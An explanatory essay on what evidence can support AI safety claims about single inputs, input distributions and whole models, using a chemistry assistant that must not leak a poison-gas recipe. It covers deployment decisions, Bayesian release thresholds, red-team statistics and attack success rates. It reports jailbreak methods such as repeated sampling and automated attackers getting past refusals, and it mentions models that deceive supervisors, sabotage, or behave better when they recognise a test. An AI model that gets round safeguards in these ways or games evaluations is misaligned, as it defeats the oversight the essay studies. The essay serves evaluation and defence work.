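# Safety claims about single inputs, input distributions and whole AI models: what each can support

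## What a safety claim can be about: an input, a distribution of inputs, or a model

A safety claim about an AI model is a statement that the model will not do some particular harm, or will do it only rarely. Developers make such claims before they release a model, and regulators, customers and outside testers have to judge them. The evidence for a claim may concern the model's answer to one input, how often the model fails across some population of inputs, or the model as a whole, whatever input it receives. A developer who has collected ten thousand harmless answers would often like to say that the model is safe, but collecting more harmless answers is not always enough to support that claim.

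Suppose a company offers a chat assistant for school and household chemistry. The assistant must not give anyone working instructions for making a certain poison gas. We'll call those instructions the recipe, and count an answer as a failure only if it contains them.

### Inputs, answers and q(x)

An input, written x, is everything the model receives before it answers: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the conversation so far, any files, and whatever the model's tools have returned. In everyday talk, "the prompt" means only the user's last message. "How do I make the gas?" as an opening message and the same question after forty messages of chemistry homework are different inputs. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) distinguish a query, which is what a tester wants to ask, from the many inputs that can express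 it. A tester who reports "we asked about the gas and it refused" has usually tried only one of those inputs.

A language model can give different answers to the same input. The model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Each input x therefore has a probability, q(x), that one sampled answer is a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) define the same quantity in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* and point out that safety has two axes, the spread of inputs that lead to harm and the spread of answers to any one input. A single answer is one draw along the second axis, so it shows whether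 that draw failed but isn't enough to determine q(x), which can be anything from 0 to 1. Judging each prompt on one answer puts 7.6% of prompts in the wrong class, according to *The Instability of Safety* (2025).

The value of q(x) depends on the weights, the input, the sampling settings, and the person or program that judges whether an answer counts as "working instructions". The sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how random each draw is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about harm rates in general, which change when the scoring rule or sampling protocol changes, even if the model does not. A per-input claim is about q(x), or about one answer, for one stated input, and it should specify the settings and the judge.

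*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components. Here the model is the trained weights, and the system adds prompts, tools, filters, monitors and access rules. If the company installs a filter that blocks every message naming the gas, the system's failure probability on those messages drops to zero, but the model's stays the same. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter.

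### Averages and worst cases

Let D be a distribution of inputs, that is, a collection of inputs together with how likely each one is. Next month's traffic is a distribution. So is a test set with equal weight on every question, and so is the stream of messages from people who are trying to get the recipe. The average failure rate on D is

R(D) = E[q(x)], for x drawn from D,

which is the chance of a failure when one input comes from D and the model answers it once. A per-distribution claim is a statement about R(D) for a stated D. Leave out D and there is no number to talk about. The assistant has one failure rate on homework questions and another on attackers' messages, and neither is *the* failure rate of the assistant.

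The worst case is the maximum of q(x) over all inputs. The maximum exists because a model accepts inputs only up to some fixed length, so there are finitely many possible inputs. There are still too many to check them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens. A statement about all possible inputs is a per-model claim, and so is a statement about a capability or disposition of the model.

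The choice between average-case and worst-case claims predates chatbots. Formal verification of neural networks traditionally means checking whether any input in a stated set violates a property. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed estimating the probability of a violation instead, because most applications can tolerate some risk and knowing only that a violation exists doesn't show how robust the network is. Mangal (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, considered worst-case robustness too strong for practical networks and required only robustness with probability at least 1 − ε over the input distribution.

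Mangal's case rests on the observation that real-world inputs come from non-adversarial distributions. That is reasonable for a camera on a car. It fails for the chemistry assistant users who matter here, because somebody who wants the recipe chooses inputs on purpose. For safety testing, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) instead treats the worst case across different wordings of one request, rather than the average, as the quantity of interest.

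### Five claims and what would refute them

Most safety claims have one of five logical forms. In their strictest versions they look like this:

| Claim | Meaning | Single observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some input fails | q(x) > 0 for at least one x | None: a refutation has to cover every input |
| This input is safe | q(x) = 0 for the stated x | One failure on x |
| The rate on D is at most ε | R(D) ≤ ε | None, unless ε = 0 |
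| No input fails | q(x) = 0 for every x | One failure on any input |
| The model cannot do this | Under no conditions does the model succeed reliably | One demonstration of reliable success, under any conditions |

One bad answer proves that some input fails, but no feasible number of good answers can prove that none does. Likewise, when the method of Webb and colleagues finds a violation, it proves that violations exist, but when its search finds none, it gives only a statistical estimate.

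An occasional failure does not by itself refute a claim about a failure rate, because any rate above zero implies some failures. The evidence against such a claim comes from the number of failures in a test. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a test of 100 independent draws would produce two or more failures only about once in 20,000 tests, so a company that claimed this rate and saw that result should probably drop the claim.

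The strict versions require q(x) = 0, which is almost never true. The step that turns scores into probabilities normally gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, every possible text, including the recipe, has a tiny chance of following every input. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and emits tokens at random. It would eventually print the recipe, but nobody would worry about that.

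Usable versions of the claims therefore need a threshold t. An input counts as safe if q(x) ≤ t, and the claim that no input fails holds if q(x) ≤ t for every input. One failure then no longer refutes either claim, so the tester has to rerun the same input to see how often it fails. For the recipe, t has to be very small, because one leak does the damage and a patient user can ask again. The chance of at least one failure in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − q(x))^k. At q(x) = 0.0001, a user who tries 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the recipe.

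"The model cannot do this" is a claim about capability. Harding and Sharadin hold that a model has a capability if, under some background conditions (a way of prompting, a sampling procedure), it reliably succeeds at the task when its output is directed at the task. On this account, a refusal is weak evidence of inability, because the model may succeed under other conditions.

Getting the recipe out of the assistant can also mislead. If a user pastes in the recipe and asks the assistant to repeat it, the output shows only that the assistant can copy. So neither "no input fails" nor "the model cannot do this" implies the other. An assistant that refuses every request for the recipe may still have learned it, and one that never learned it may still fail by repeating the pasted text.

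Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, count a model as unable to cause a harm only if it is incapable of doing so in any realistic setting. In their standard argument, the model must still fail at stand-in tasks after fine-tuning (further training) meant to make it succeed. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes capabilities that are completely absent, partially present and robustly present. A tester who disproves complete absence has not yet shown which of the other two holds. These claims all concern capability, and whether safety is a property of a model at all, apart from its use, is disputed.

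### Two assistants with the same average

Suppose D consists of just 10,000 inputs, all equally likely, and compare two versions of the assistant. The keyhole version has one input, some odd phrase, with q(x) = 1, and q(x) = 0 for the other 9,999. The leaky version has q(x) = 0.0001 for every input. The averages are identical:

- keyhole: R(D) = (1 × 1 + 9,999 × 0) / 10,000 = 0.0001
- leaky: R(D) = (10,000 × 0.0001) / 10,000 = 0.0001

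The worst cases are 1 and 0.0001.

A tester who draws a random input for each trial and takes one answer cannot tell the keyhole version from the leaky version. In both, each trial fails independently with probability 1 in 10,000, so the number of failures has the same distribution however long the test runs. To tell them apart, the tester must retry an input that failed, because the keyhole version will fail on it again and the leaky version almost certainly won't.

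Users would notice sooner. Say the odd phrase gets onto a web forum and 1 message in 100 now contains it. The keyhole version's failure rate rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 100, with no change to the model. The leaky version stays at 1 in 10,000 for any mix of these inputs, because its q(x) is the same everywhere. In general R(D) can never exceed the maximum of q(x), whatever D is, so a bound on the worst case survives a change in traffic and a bound on one average need not. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give this as a reason to care about the worst case: a shift in the distribution can make it much more likely. (How to estimate failures too rare to sample is a subject of its own.)

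The keyhole version is easier to repair because the company can block the phrase after discovering it, whereas the leaky version has nothing to block.

An average does still carry some information about individual inputs. Inputs with q(x) ≥ t each contribute at least t to the average, so their share multiplied by t cannot exceed R(D). Dividing by t gives Markov's inequality:

share of inputs in D with q(x) ≥ t ≤ R(D) / t.

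With R(D) = 0.0001, at most 2 of the 10,000 inputs can fail half the time or more, and at most 100 can fail 1% of the time or more. At t = 1, the bound allows one input that always fails. The keyhole version has exactly one such input, so the bound can't be tightened without further assumptions.

The inequality doesn't identify which inputs are bad, and the share it bounds is the share under D, so an input that D leaves out can have any q(x). If a single input makes up a tenth of the traffic, it contributes q(x)/10 to the average. That contribution cannot exceed 0.0001, so q(x) is at most 0.001. A low average is therefore decent evidence about the questions everybody asks, but close to worthless as evidence about an odd phrase that one user in a million will try.

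### Where the evidence comes from

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make the model or system fail. A campaign is one complete search, in which the team chooses later inputs based on the results of earlier ones. The team directly sees only the answers to the individual inputs it tried.

A test set is a fixed collection of inputs on which testers count failures. If the inputs are a fair sample from some distribution, the count is direct evidence about the average failure rate on that distribution.

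A runtime monitor is a classifier or probe that checks inputs, answers or internal activity while the system is in use, and can block or flag them. It works on one case at a time.

The goal of formal verification is a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. The set is often small, such as all inputs within a certain distance of one given input.

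In an interpretability audit, investigators look for hidden goals, knowledge or behaviour in a model's internal activity. They get closer to examining the model itself than anyone else does, but a model has internal activity only while it processes an input, so they observe only its activity on the inputs they chose to run.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. One of its sample claims is that a system is safe for text-only inputs from internal data sources when authorised employees use it. This claim specifies the set of inputs but not whether "safe" means a low average failure rate across them or no failures at all.

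An argument makes a change of unit when it goes from evidence about an input, a distribution or a model to a conclusion about another of these. Such an argument can be sound, but it needs an extra premise, called a linking assumption. Clymer and colleagues give an example: a red team's results support a claim of inability only if the team is about as good as the users, and the AI systems themselves, at finding ways to cause harm. If the chemistry company's red team spent two weeks on the assistant and never got the recipe, the claim that nobody else will get it depends on how the team's skill compares with that of everyone who will ever try.

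## Deciding which claim a deployment decision needs

The chemistry company's two weeks of failed attacks may be decent evidence for deciding whether to put the assistant on a website, but close to worthless for deciding whether to publish its weights. On a website, the company can watch the traffic and switch the assistant off when something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, strangers can retrain them on their own machines, which the red team never tried. So before collecting evidence, a developer should settle what the decision is, who will choose the inputs, and how much failure would be too much.

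### Five decisions and their claims

| Decision | Who chooses the inputs | Claim needed | Tolerable failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or block one request | One user, who has already chosen | Per-input, about the system | A small chance that this answer does harm |
| Release behind a monitored interface | Every user, including attackers | Per-distribution, about the system, with a separate rate for attackers | A rate that depends on the number of attempts |
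| Release the weights | Anyone, and they can change the weights too | Per-model, about capability | Worst case: no working recipe, even after retraining |
| Give an agent standing permissions | Staff, plus anyone whose text reaches the agent | Per-model, about dispositions, or a hard limit on the agent's actions | Worst case for actions nobody can undo, a rate for the rest |
| Replace one version with the next | The same people as before | A comparison of the two versions on the same inputs | No more failures than the old version |

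When a single message x arrives, the company doesn't need to know how the assistant treats other people's questions. If a filter reads each answer before the system releases it, the company doesn't need to know q(x) either, only whether this answer contains the recipe. But q(x) matters again if the user can keep regenerating the answer. Correctly blocking an answer is evidence about the filter rather than the model.

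Releasing the assistant behind an interface requires a claim about its failure rate. Suppose it receives 120 million messages a year and 12,000 of them are attempts to get the recipe. If the company will accept a 1% chance of a leak in a year, the failure rate on those attempts can be at most 0.01/12,000, or 1 in 1.2 million. The average failure rate over all traffic doesn't help here, because it could be as low as 1 in 10,000 even if every attempt succeeded.

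OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three claims that a developer could make about malicious users: that the model refuses them and withstands jailbreaks (inputs written to get around refusals), that monitoring stops them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access won't misuse it. Claiming that a model withstands jailbreaks is close to making a worst-case claim, whereas vetting users changes D by keeping attackers out of it. Monitoring that catches people after the event suits harms that build up over many answers, but it does little about the recipe, because the user already has it by the time anyone suspends the account.

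None of this helps if someone steals the weights. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore recommends an argument that covers both theft of the weights and use of the product.

A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer controls how people access it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it. Even a very good refusal rate therefore describes only the original model, which anyone who downloads it can modify. The developer needs a claim that the model can't supply dangerous instructions even after someone fine-tunes it to do so. OpenAI plans to fine-tune a model during testing if it will release the weights, and it treats any one round of capability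 testing as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model.

The developer also can't reverse the release. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that AI developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act, lists withdrawal and recall among the remedies when a model's risks turn out to be unacceptable. A company can stop offering the download, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

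With an agent, people who aren't users may choose the inputs. If the chemistry company lets the assistant read the purchasing department's email and order supplies, anyone who writes to purchasing chooses part of the agent's input, and a failure results in an order instead of text. Small failure rates also add up over many actions. An agent that takes 200 actions a day takes 73,000 in a year, and if each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of doing serious damage, the chance of at least one such action in the year is 52%.

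The agent might also do harm that no outsider asked for. OpenAI separately lists possible claims about a misaligned model, meaning one that causes the harm autonomously: it can't carry out such tasks on its own, it applies human values in new settings, it follows instructions that rule out the harm, oversight catches it, or the system gives it no means of acting. The last claim is usually the easiest to check because it doesn't depend on what the model is disposed to do. If the ordering software rejects every restricted substance, the agent can't order one through it on any input. This is a worst-case claim about the system, and it still holds if the model's weights change.

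Some jobs require giving an AI system extensive access to sensitive assets. If the system could also plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, Anthropic recommends making a strong argument that it won't. The company expects that argument to draw on access restrictions, capability tests, monitoring, and evidence that the model lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage.

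Replacing a version is different because the alternative is the old assistant, which already has a record, so the decision needs a comparative claim. The European Commission allows a provider to argue that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that meets the criteria for a safe one. Equal average failure rates aren't enough to support that claim, because the new version could fail on a different phrase, which isn't on the company's block list.

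### How strong the evidence must be

Evidence rarely makes a claim certain, so the developer needs a rule for when to stop testing and release. Kaur derives one from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let a needless delay of a safe model cost 1 unit and the release of an unsafe model cost L units. The expected cost of releasing is L × P(unsafe), and the expected cost of delaying is P(safe). Releasing is the better choice when the first is no larger than the second, that is, when

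P(unsafe) / P(safe) ≤ 1/L.

The left-hand side is the odds of "unsafe" after seeing the evidence, or the posterior odds. By Bayes' theorem, these equal the prior odds O (the odds before the test) multiplied by the likelihood ratio

Λ = P(clean result | unsafe) / P(clean result | safe).

So O × Λ must be at most 1/L, and a clean result justifies release only if

Λ ≤ 1 / (L·O).

If L = 100 and the odds that the model is unsafe start out even (O = 1), the clean result must multiply those odds by 0.01 or less, which leaves a probability of "unsafe" just under 1%. If safe models always pass the test, unsafe models must pass it at most 1 time in 100.

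If a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, passing a test that catches 90% of unsafe models still leaves a 9% chance that it is unsafe. Releasing it would then have an expected loss of about 9.1 units, compared with 0.9 for delaying, so the test is too weak to justify release. The number of clean answers a sufficient test requires depends on the failure rate that counts as unsafe. Kaur's figure is 9,204 prompts if "unsafe" means 1 failure in 1,000 and "safe" means half that rate.

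The prior matters as much as L does. At prior odds of 1 to 9, the required factor is 0.09, so the test that catches 90% falls just short. At 1 to 200, the required factor is 2, so the company could release without any test because the odds are already below 1 to 100. A developer who wants to skip testing can therefore do so by assuming a low enough prior, and a reviewer should ask where the prior came from.

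L also varies between the five decisions. It is larger for releasing open weights than for deploying on a website, because a mistaken release of weights can't be undone. It may also be larger for an upgrade, since waiting does little harm while the old version still works, although a good record for the old version can lower the prior odds. A company will probably arrive at a smaller L than a regulator would if it loses sales by waiting and other people would bear most of the harm.

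The same rule applies to a single request. Suppose leaking the recipe is a million times worse than withholding a harmless answer, and the odds that a typical answer contains it are 1 to 100 million. The system can send that answer without further checks. But if a filter flags the answer, and flags are 10,000 times as likely on a leak as on a harmless answer, the odds rise to 1 to 10,000, and the system should block it. Nearly all the answers blocked this way will be harmless, but blocking them is still justified because a leak is so much worse.

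"Unsafe" in the formula must mean that the claim the decision needs is false. If it means "this model can produce the recipe when prompted in some way", a clean run through a test set is nearly useless. Kaur puts Λ close to 1 in that case, however many prompts are used, because a capable model would pass almost as often as an incapable one. Evidence that is strong enough to approve a website launch may therefore barely change the odds for an open release.

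Developers rarely have such precise numbers. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has treated models as over a capability threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had reached it. A developer with a large L should do this. The formula is still useful without exact inputs, because applying it requires a developer who calls the evidence sufficient to say what prior and L would make it so.

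### Whether safety belongs to the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI safety depends on context and is mostly not a property of a model. The chemistry assistant shows why this view is appealing. A parent might sensibly ask it, "Which cleaning products should I never mix?", but someone who wants to hurt a flatmate could ask the same question and use the answer. The model receives identical text in both cases, so nothing in its weights can distinguish them.

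The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe replies that safety is sometimes a model property, in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. Other interventions belong at the level of the system or the setting in which people use it, and O'Keefe thinks it takes skill to work out the right level for each.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because one can believe both that context determines whether an answer does harm and that training is the best place to prevent that harm. For example, a company that keeps the poison gas recipe out of the training data is changing the model, even though the harm a leaked recipe does depends on who has it.

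Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument when the decision concerns a single request. Who is asking and what the filter catches can be enough to settle it, so the company doesn't need to judge the model as a whole. The same is true of much of a monitored release, where account checks and limits on retries change the failure rate the public faces without changing the weights.

Open weights are the hardest case for the view that safety depends on context. Once the developer releases the model, it loses control of nearly everything else, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights. Context still matters, because a dangerous recipe adds less risk if other models already give it out freely. When Google judges residual risk, it considers what other publicly available models can already do.

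The agent needs claims about both its context and its model. Its permissions are part of the context, and they limit the damage it can do. A disposition to deceive its supervisors would come with the weights to every organisation that installed them, and changing the agent's permissions wouldn't remove it. If an upgrade changes only the weights and leaves the system prompt, tools and users the same, any difference in the underlying failure rate must come from the model. So a *difference* in safety can be a property of the model even where the absolute level depends on context.

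### What counts as the same model

A new system prompt changes the model's inputs but not its weights, so the model itself is the same. Earlier claims about single inputs remain true, but no user will send those inputs again because each one included the old system prompt. The average failure rate needs to be measured again on the new inputs. A claim about all inputs still holds because it already covered every possible system prompt.

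Adding tools also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it introduces a new kind of input, the text that the tools return, and can turn a harmless answer into a harmful action. If the chemistry assistant gains web search, it may fetch a recipe that it never learned. The claim "users can't get the recipe from the assistant" may then be false, even though the recipe is still not in the model's weights.

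A fine-tuned version of a model has new weights, and so does a new checkpoint (a state of the model saved during training). Strictly speaking, each is a different model, so every earlier claim needs a linking assumption to carry over. Companies count more loosely. Google treats checkpoints and versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, and it provides for additional testing of new versions. This is sensible for record-keeping, but a shared name is not evidence that two sets of weights behave alike.

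OpenAI explicitly assumes that if a model did not cross its "High" capability threshold, versions that the company fine-tunes, distils (trains a new model to imitate the old one) or quantises (stores the weights at lower precision) will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This is plausible for claims that a model is unable to do something, since compressing a model that can't design a weapon is unlikely to teach it how. The assumption would be much weaker for refusals, because fine-tuning can remove them without making the model any more capable.

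The rules for retesting reflect that difference. Google requires a new critical capability assessment of a later version if the version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if the company believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. A version that was only more willing to help with dangerous requests would not meet this test, although Google may revise its assessment of the safeguards after release. The European Commission's rule covers more kinds of change. A provider must update its report on a model when there are reasonable grounds to think that its justification no longer holds, and the listed examples include changes in propensities as well as capabilities, whether from further training, new tools, or more computing power at the time of answering.

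Some of the Commission's other examples, such as a serious incident with a similar model or a better testing method, involve no change to the model. If somebody invented a stronger jailbreak, the chemistry company's red-team result would become much weaker evidence even though the assistant had not changed. The provider must state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If it deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. OpenAI likewise reopens its assessment when it enables fine-tuning, releases weights or adds significant features, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply.

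A usable claim about the assistant would therefore include the conditions that would end it. It might read: "With these weights, this system prompt, no web access and the current filter, fewer than 1 in 1.2 million attempts to get the recipe succeed. This claim lapses if any of those four things changes, or if anyone publishes an attack that our red team did not try."

### Whether company and EU thresholds attach to models or systems

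In the texts in force in late 2026, most thresholds are based on what a model can do, but permission to release it usually applies to a particular deployment.

The European Commission is the most explicit about focusing on models. Its chapter concerns providers of the most advanced general-purpose models "and not AI systems". The risk tiers a provider sets must refer to model capabilities and may also refer to propensities or risk estimates. The provider must still consider the foreseeable system architecture, the software that others may foreseeably build around the model, and the computing power likely to be available while it runs.

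Google's Critical Capability Levels mark where a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. After a model reaches a level for misuse, Google judges whether the remaining risk of each proposed external deployment is acceptable. The company tries to test models with the extra software and computing power that users are likely to add, so its judgment of a model is partly a forecast about the systems that will include it. One level depends on actual use and applies when a model "has been used" to speed up AI development substantially. Google expects this acceleration to come from models built into workflows, not from a model alone.

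OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do but places the resulting duties on "covered systems". The distinction matters less than it might, because OpenAI tests a version of the model with hardly any safety refusals, at its most capable settings and with the best supporting software available. When it published a newer framework in May 2026, OpenAI described the older one as still "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The newer framework also sets most of its tiers by model capability. Harmful manipulation is an exception, because OpenAI thinks system-level measures, such as monitoring after release, may address it better than testing the model beforehand.

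Anthropic has moved furthest from setting thresholds for the model alone. Version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 2026, lists "capability or usage" thresholds and defines most of them in terms of AI systems. The threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings requires that people rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access. The same weights could therefore cross this threshold at a company that gives them extensive access to its servers, but not at one that uses them to draft letters. One of the two tests for automated research is whether Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the overall speed of AI progress that automation could plausibly explain. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports, including the August 2026 report, assess its publicly deployed models together.

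These thresholds also determine which kind of claim a developer has to defend. If a model reaches none of Google's capability levels, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because the model shouldn't have the abilities that the severe scenarios require. That is a claim about what the model itself can't do, so it holds whether people use the model through an interface or download its weights. Once a model reaches a misuse level, the developer can no longer claim inability and has to argue from safeguards, which is a claim about a system. That argument can justify a monitored release, but it can't justify publishing the weights if it depends on filters and refusals that anyone who downloads the model can remove.

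## Red-teaming: what a found failure shows and what an empty search shows

If the chemistry company's red team had got the recipe on the last afternoon of its two weeks, that one answer would have outweighed every earlier refusal. Since the team didn't get it, the value of those two weeks as evidence depends on how good the search was.

A red team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, asked a commercial system how to make a lethal mixture, and the system declined. After thousands of automated prompts, it supplied a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If the testers had stopped a little sooner, they would have reported finding no failure in the same system.

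### What one failure proves

A flagged answer needs checking before it counts as a failure, because red teams often use a program to judge the answers, and the program makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 harmless answers and the team collects 5,000 answers, the team should expect about five false alarms even if all of them are harmless. Somebody has to run the input again, and a chemist has to read the result. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of two Anthropic models, took a similar precaution by putting every apparently successful jailbreak through a second, independent round of judging.

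Kaur calculates how much a reproduced failure raises the odds that the model can produce the recipe. Let ε be the chance that the whole procedure, including its checks, would report a failure for a model that can't produce the recipe. A reported failure then multiplies those odds by about 1/ε. If ε is 1 in 100, that is a factor of about 100.

The same failure may be weak evidence about how often the model fails. Suppose testers try 520 independent prompts, get one failure, and want to know whether the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. Kaur calculates that this result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 1.54. If the candidate rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, one failure favours the lower rate, because a model that failed 1% of the time would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts.

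A failure of the system is normally also a failure of the model inside it, because the model wrote the harmful answer (unless it copied the answer from the user or a tool). But a search that finds no failures in the system doesn't show that the model has none. The model may have repeatedly written harmful answers that a filter blocked, and a team that sees only the filtered output wouldn't know.

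### How much an empty search is worth

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that failing to find a way to misuse a system is reassuring only if the testers are better at finding one than attackers are. This is slightly stricter than Clymer and colleagues' premise that the red team is about as good as the users. Barnett and Thiergart give an example of how much the testers matter. In an early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. Other testers gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt.

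Kaur expresses the quality of a search as two numbers. Let q1 be the chance that a campaign finds a failure if the model is unsafe, and q0 the chance that it finds one if the model is acceptable. Both describe a whole campaign, unlike q(x), which describes one answer to one input. An empty campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0), so the evidence it carries is

|log2((1 − q1) / (1 − q0))| bits.

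Each bit halves the odds. Compare a sharp red team, which finds failures in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, with a blunt team, which finds them in 90% and 85%:

- sharp, one empty campaign: 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, which is 3.17 bits
- blunt, one empty campaign: 0.1/0.15 = 2/3, which is 0.585 bits
- blunt, five empty campaigns: 5 × 0.585 = 2.92 bits

Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula, and they don't describe any actual red team. Starting from even odds, one empty campaign by the sharp team leaves a 10% chance that the model is unsafe, and five by the blunt team leave about 12%. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than needlessly delaying a safe one, the company needs 6.64 bits of evidence, which would take three empty campaigns by the sharp team or twelve by the blunt team. If a team finds failures in 90% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones, an empty search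 by that team provides no evidence.

Both teams find failures in 90% of unsafe models, so a company that published only that figure would make them look equally good. They differ only in q0. A team could break 85% of *acceptable* models because a model can usually be acceptable and still fail on some inputs. The chemistry company, for example, decided to accept 1 successful attempt in 1.2 million. An assistant that meets this standard may still fail on some inputs, and a determined team might find one.

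This also makes the blunt team's successes weak evidence that the model is unsafe. Finding a failure multiplies the odds of an unsafe model by q1/q0, which is 9 for the sharp team but only 1.06 for the blunt one. So a leaked recipe can prove that some input fails while giving the company almost no reason to think the assistant is worse than its standard allows.

### Why a hundred probes are one trial

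The bits from separate campaigns add up only if the campaigns are independent. For a fixed list of unrelated prompts, each prompt can count as a trial. In a campaign, each probe depends on the answers so far, so fifty probes in a row may pursue the same unsuccessful approach. Kaur therefore counts a hundred such probes as one trial.

An independent repetition starts from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the first attempt. If the sharp team sent 100 probes and the company counted each as a separate campaign, it would report 317 bits of evidence instead of 3.17.

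Even that may not be enough if all the teams know the same attacks. Suppose 5% of unsafe assistants have a flaw that no current red-teamer would think of. Then at least 5% of unsafe assistants will pass however many teams the company hires, so all the empty campaigns together can't provide more than 4.3 bits of evidence, which is less than the 6.64 the company needs. To get the rest, it would have to find people who know different attacks or use another kind of evidence.

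### Testing the red team

A company can't learn q1 from the assistant it is trying to judge, since it doesn't know whether that assistant is unsafe. Kaur proposes a positive control, a model that the testers' employer already knows to be unsafe. The chemistry company could train ten copies of the assistant to leak the recipe in various circumstances, give them to the red team without saying what is wrong, and count how many leaks the team finds.

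If the team finds nine out of ten, the estimate of q1 is 0.9. But ten copies is a small sample, and the result is compatible at the usual 95% level with a true q1 as low as 0.61. With q1 at 0.61 and q0 at 0.1, an empty campaign would provide about 1.2 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. The estimate will also be too high if the planted leaks are easier to find than real ones, or if the real assistant behaves better when it recognises a test.

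Estimating q0 is harder because the company needs models it already knows are acceptable, and acceptability is what it is testing for. A cautious tester can use an upper limit on q0 instead. If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is at most 0.5, an empty campaign provides at least 2.3 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable.

Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. One exercise comes close to reporting this. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-access model with safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran the same automated attacker against Fable 5 and three earlier models and measured how many short hacking tasks it could get each model to complete. Opus 4.6, which has no safeguards that block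 hacking requests, completed most of them. With their default safeguards on, Opus 4.7 completed 73% and Opus 4.8 completed 57%. Fable 5 completed 5%.

The results on earlier models show that the attacker could get past safeguards, which makes the 5% much more informative than it would be alone. Anthropic also chose tasks that models about as capable as Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failed attack would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. These checks are only a partial control, because an attacker that succeeds on most tasks against weaker safeguards may still be unable to find a rare flaw in stronger ones.

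### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Red teams often summarise their results as an attack success rate, which is usually the share of *goals* they achieved, such as "get the recipe", rather than the share of attacks that worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine when such rates can show that one system is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger than another. They require that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and that the tests measure those quantities accurately.

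A difference in the number of tries can alone make a comparison between attacks misleading. In one published study, researchers reported an 89% success rate for their own attack and 31% for a rival on the same model, but they gave their own attack 392 answers per request and judged the most promising one, while the rival got a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success on each answer would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues put a different set of harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2, 50 times each without any jailbreak, they succeeded on 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 88% on those requests for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, with a similar number of tries and a different judge.

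The judge can create a difference where none exists. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(share of real failures flagged) × α + (share of harmless answers flagged) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true failure rate (α = 0.5) and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge flags 90% of the real failures and 30% of the harmless answers, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, it flags 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. In results they cite, a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% and 36%.

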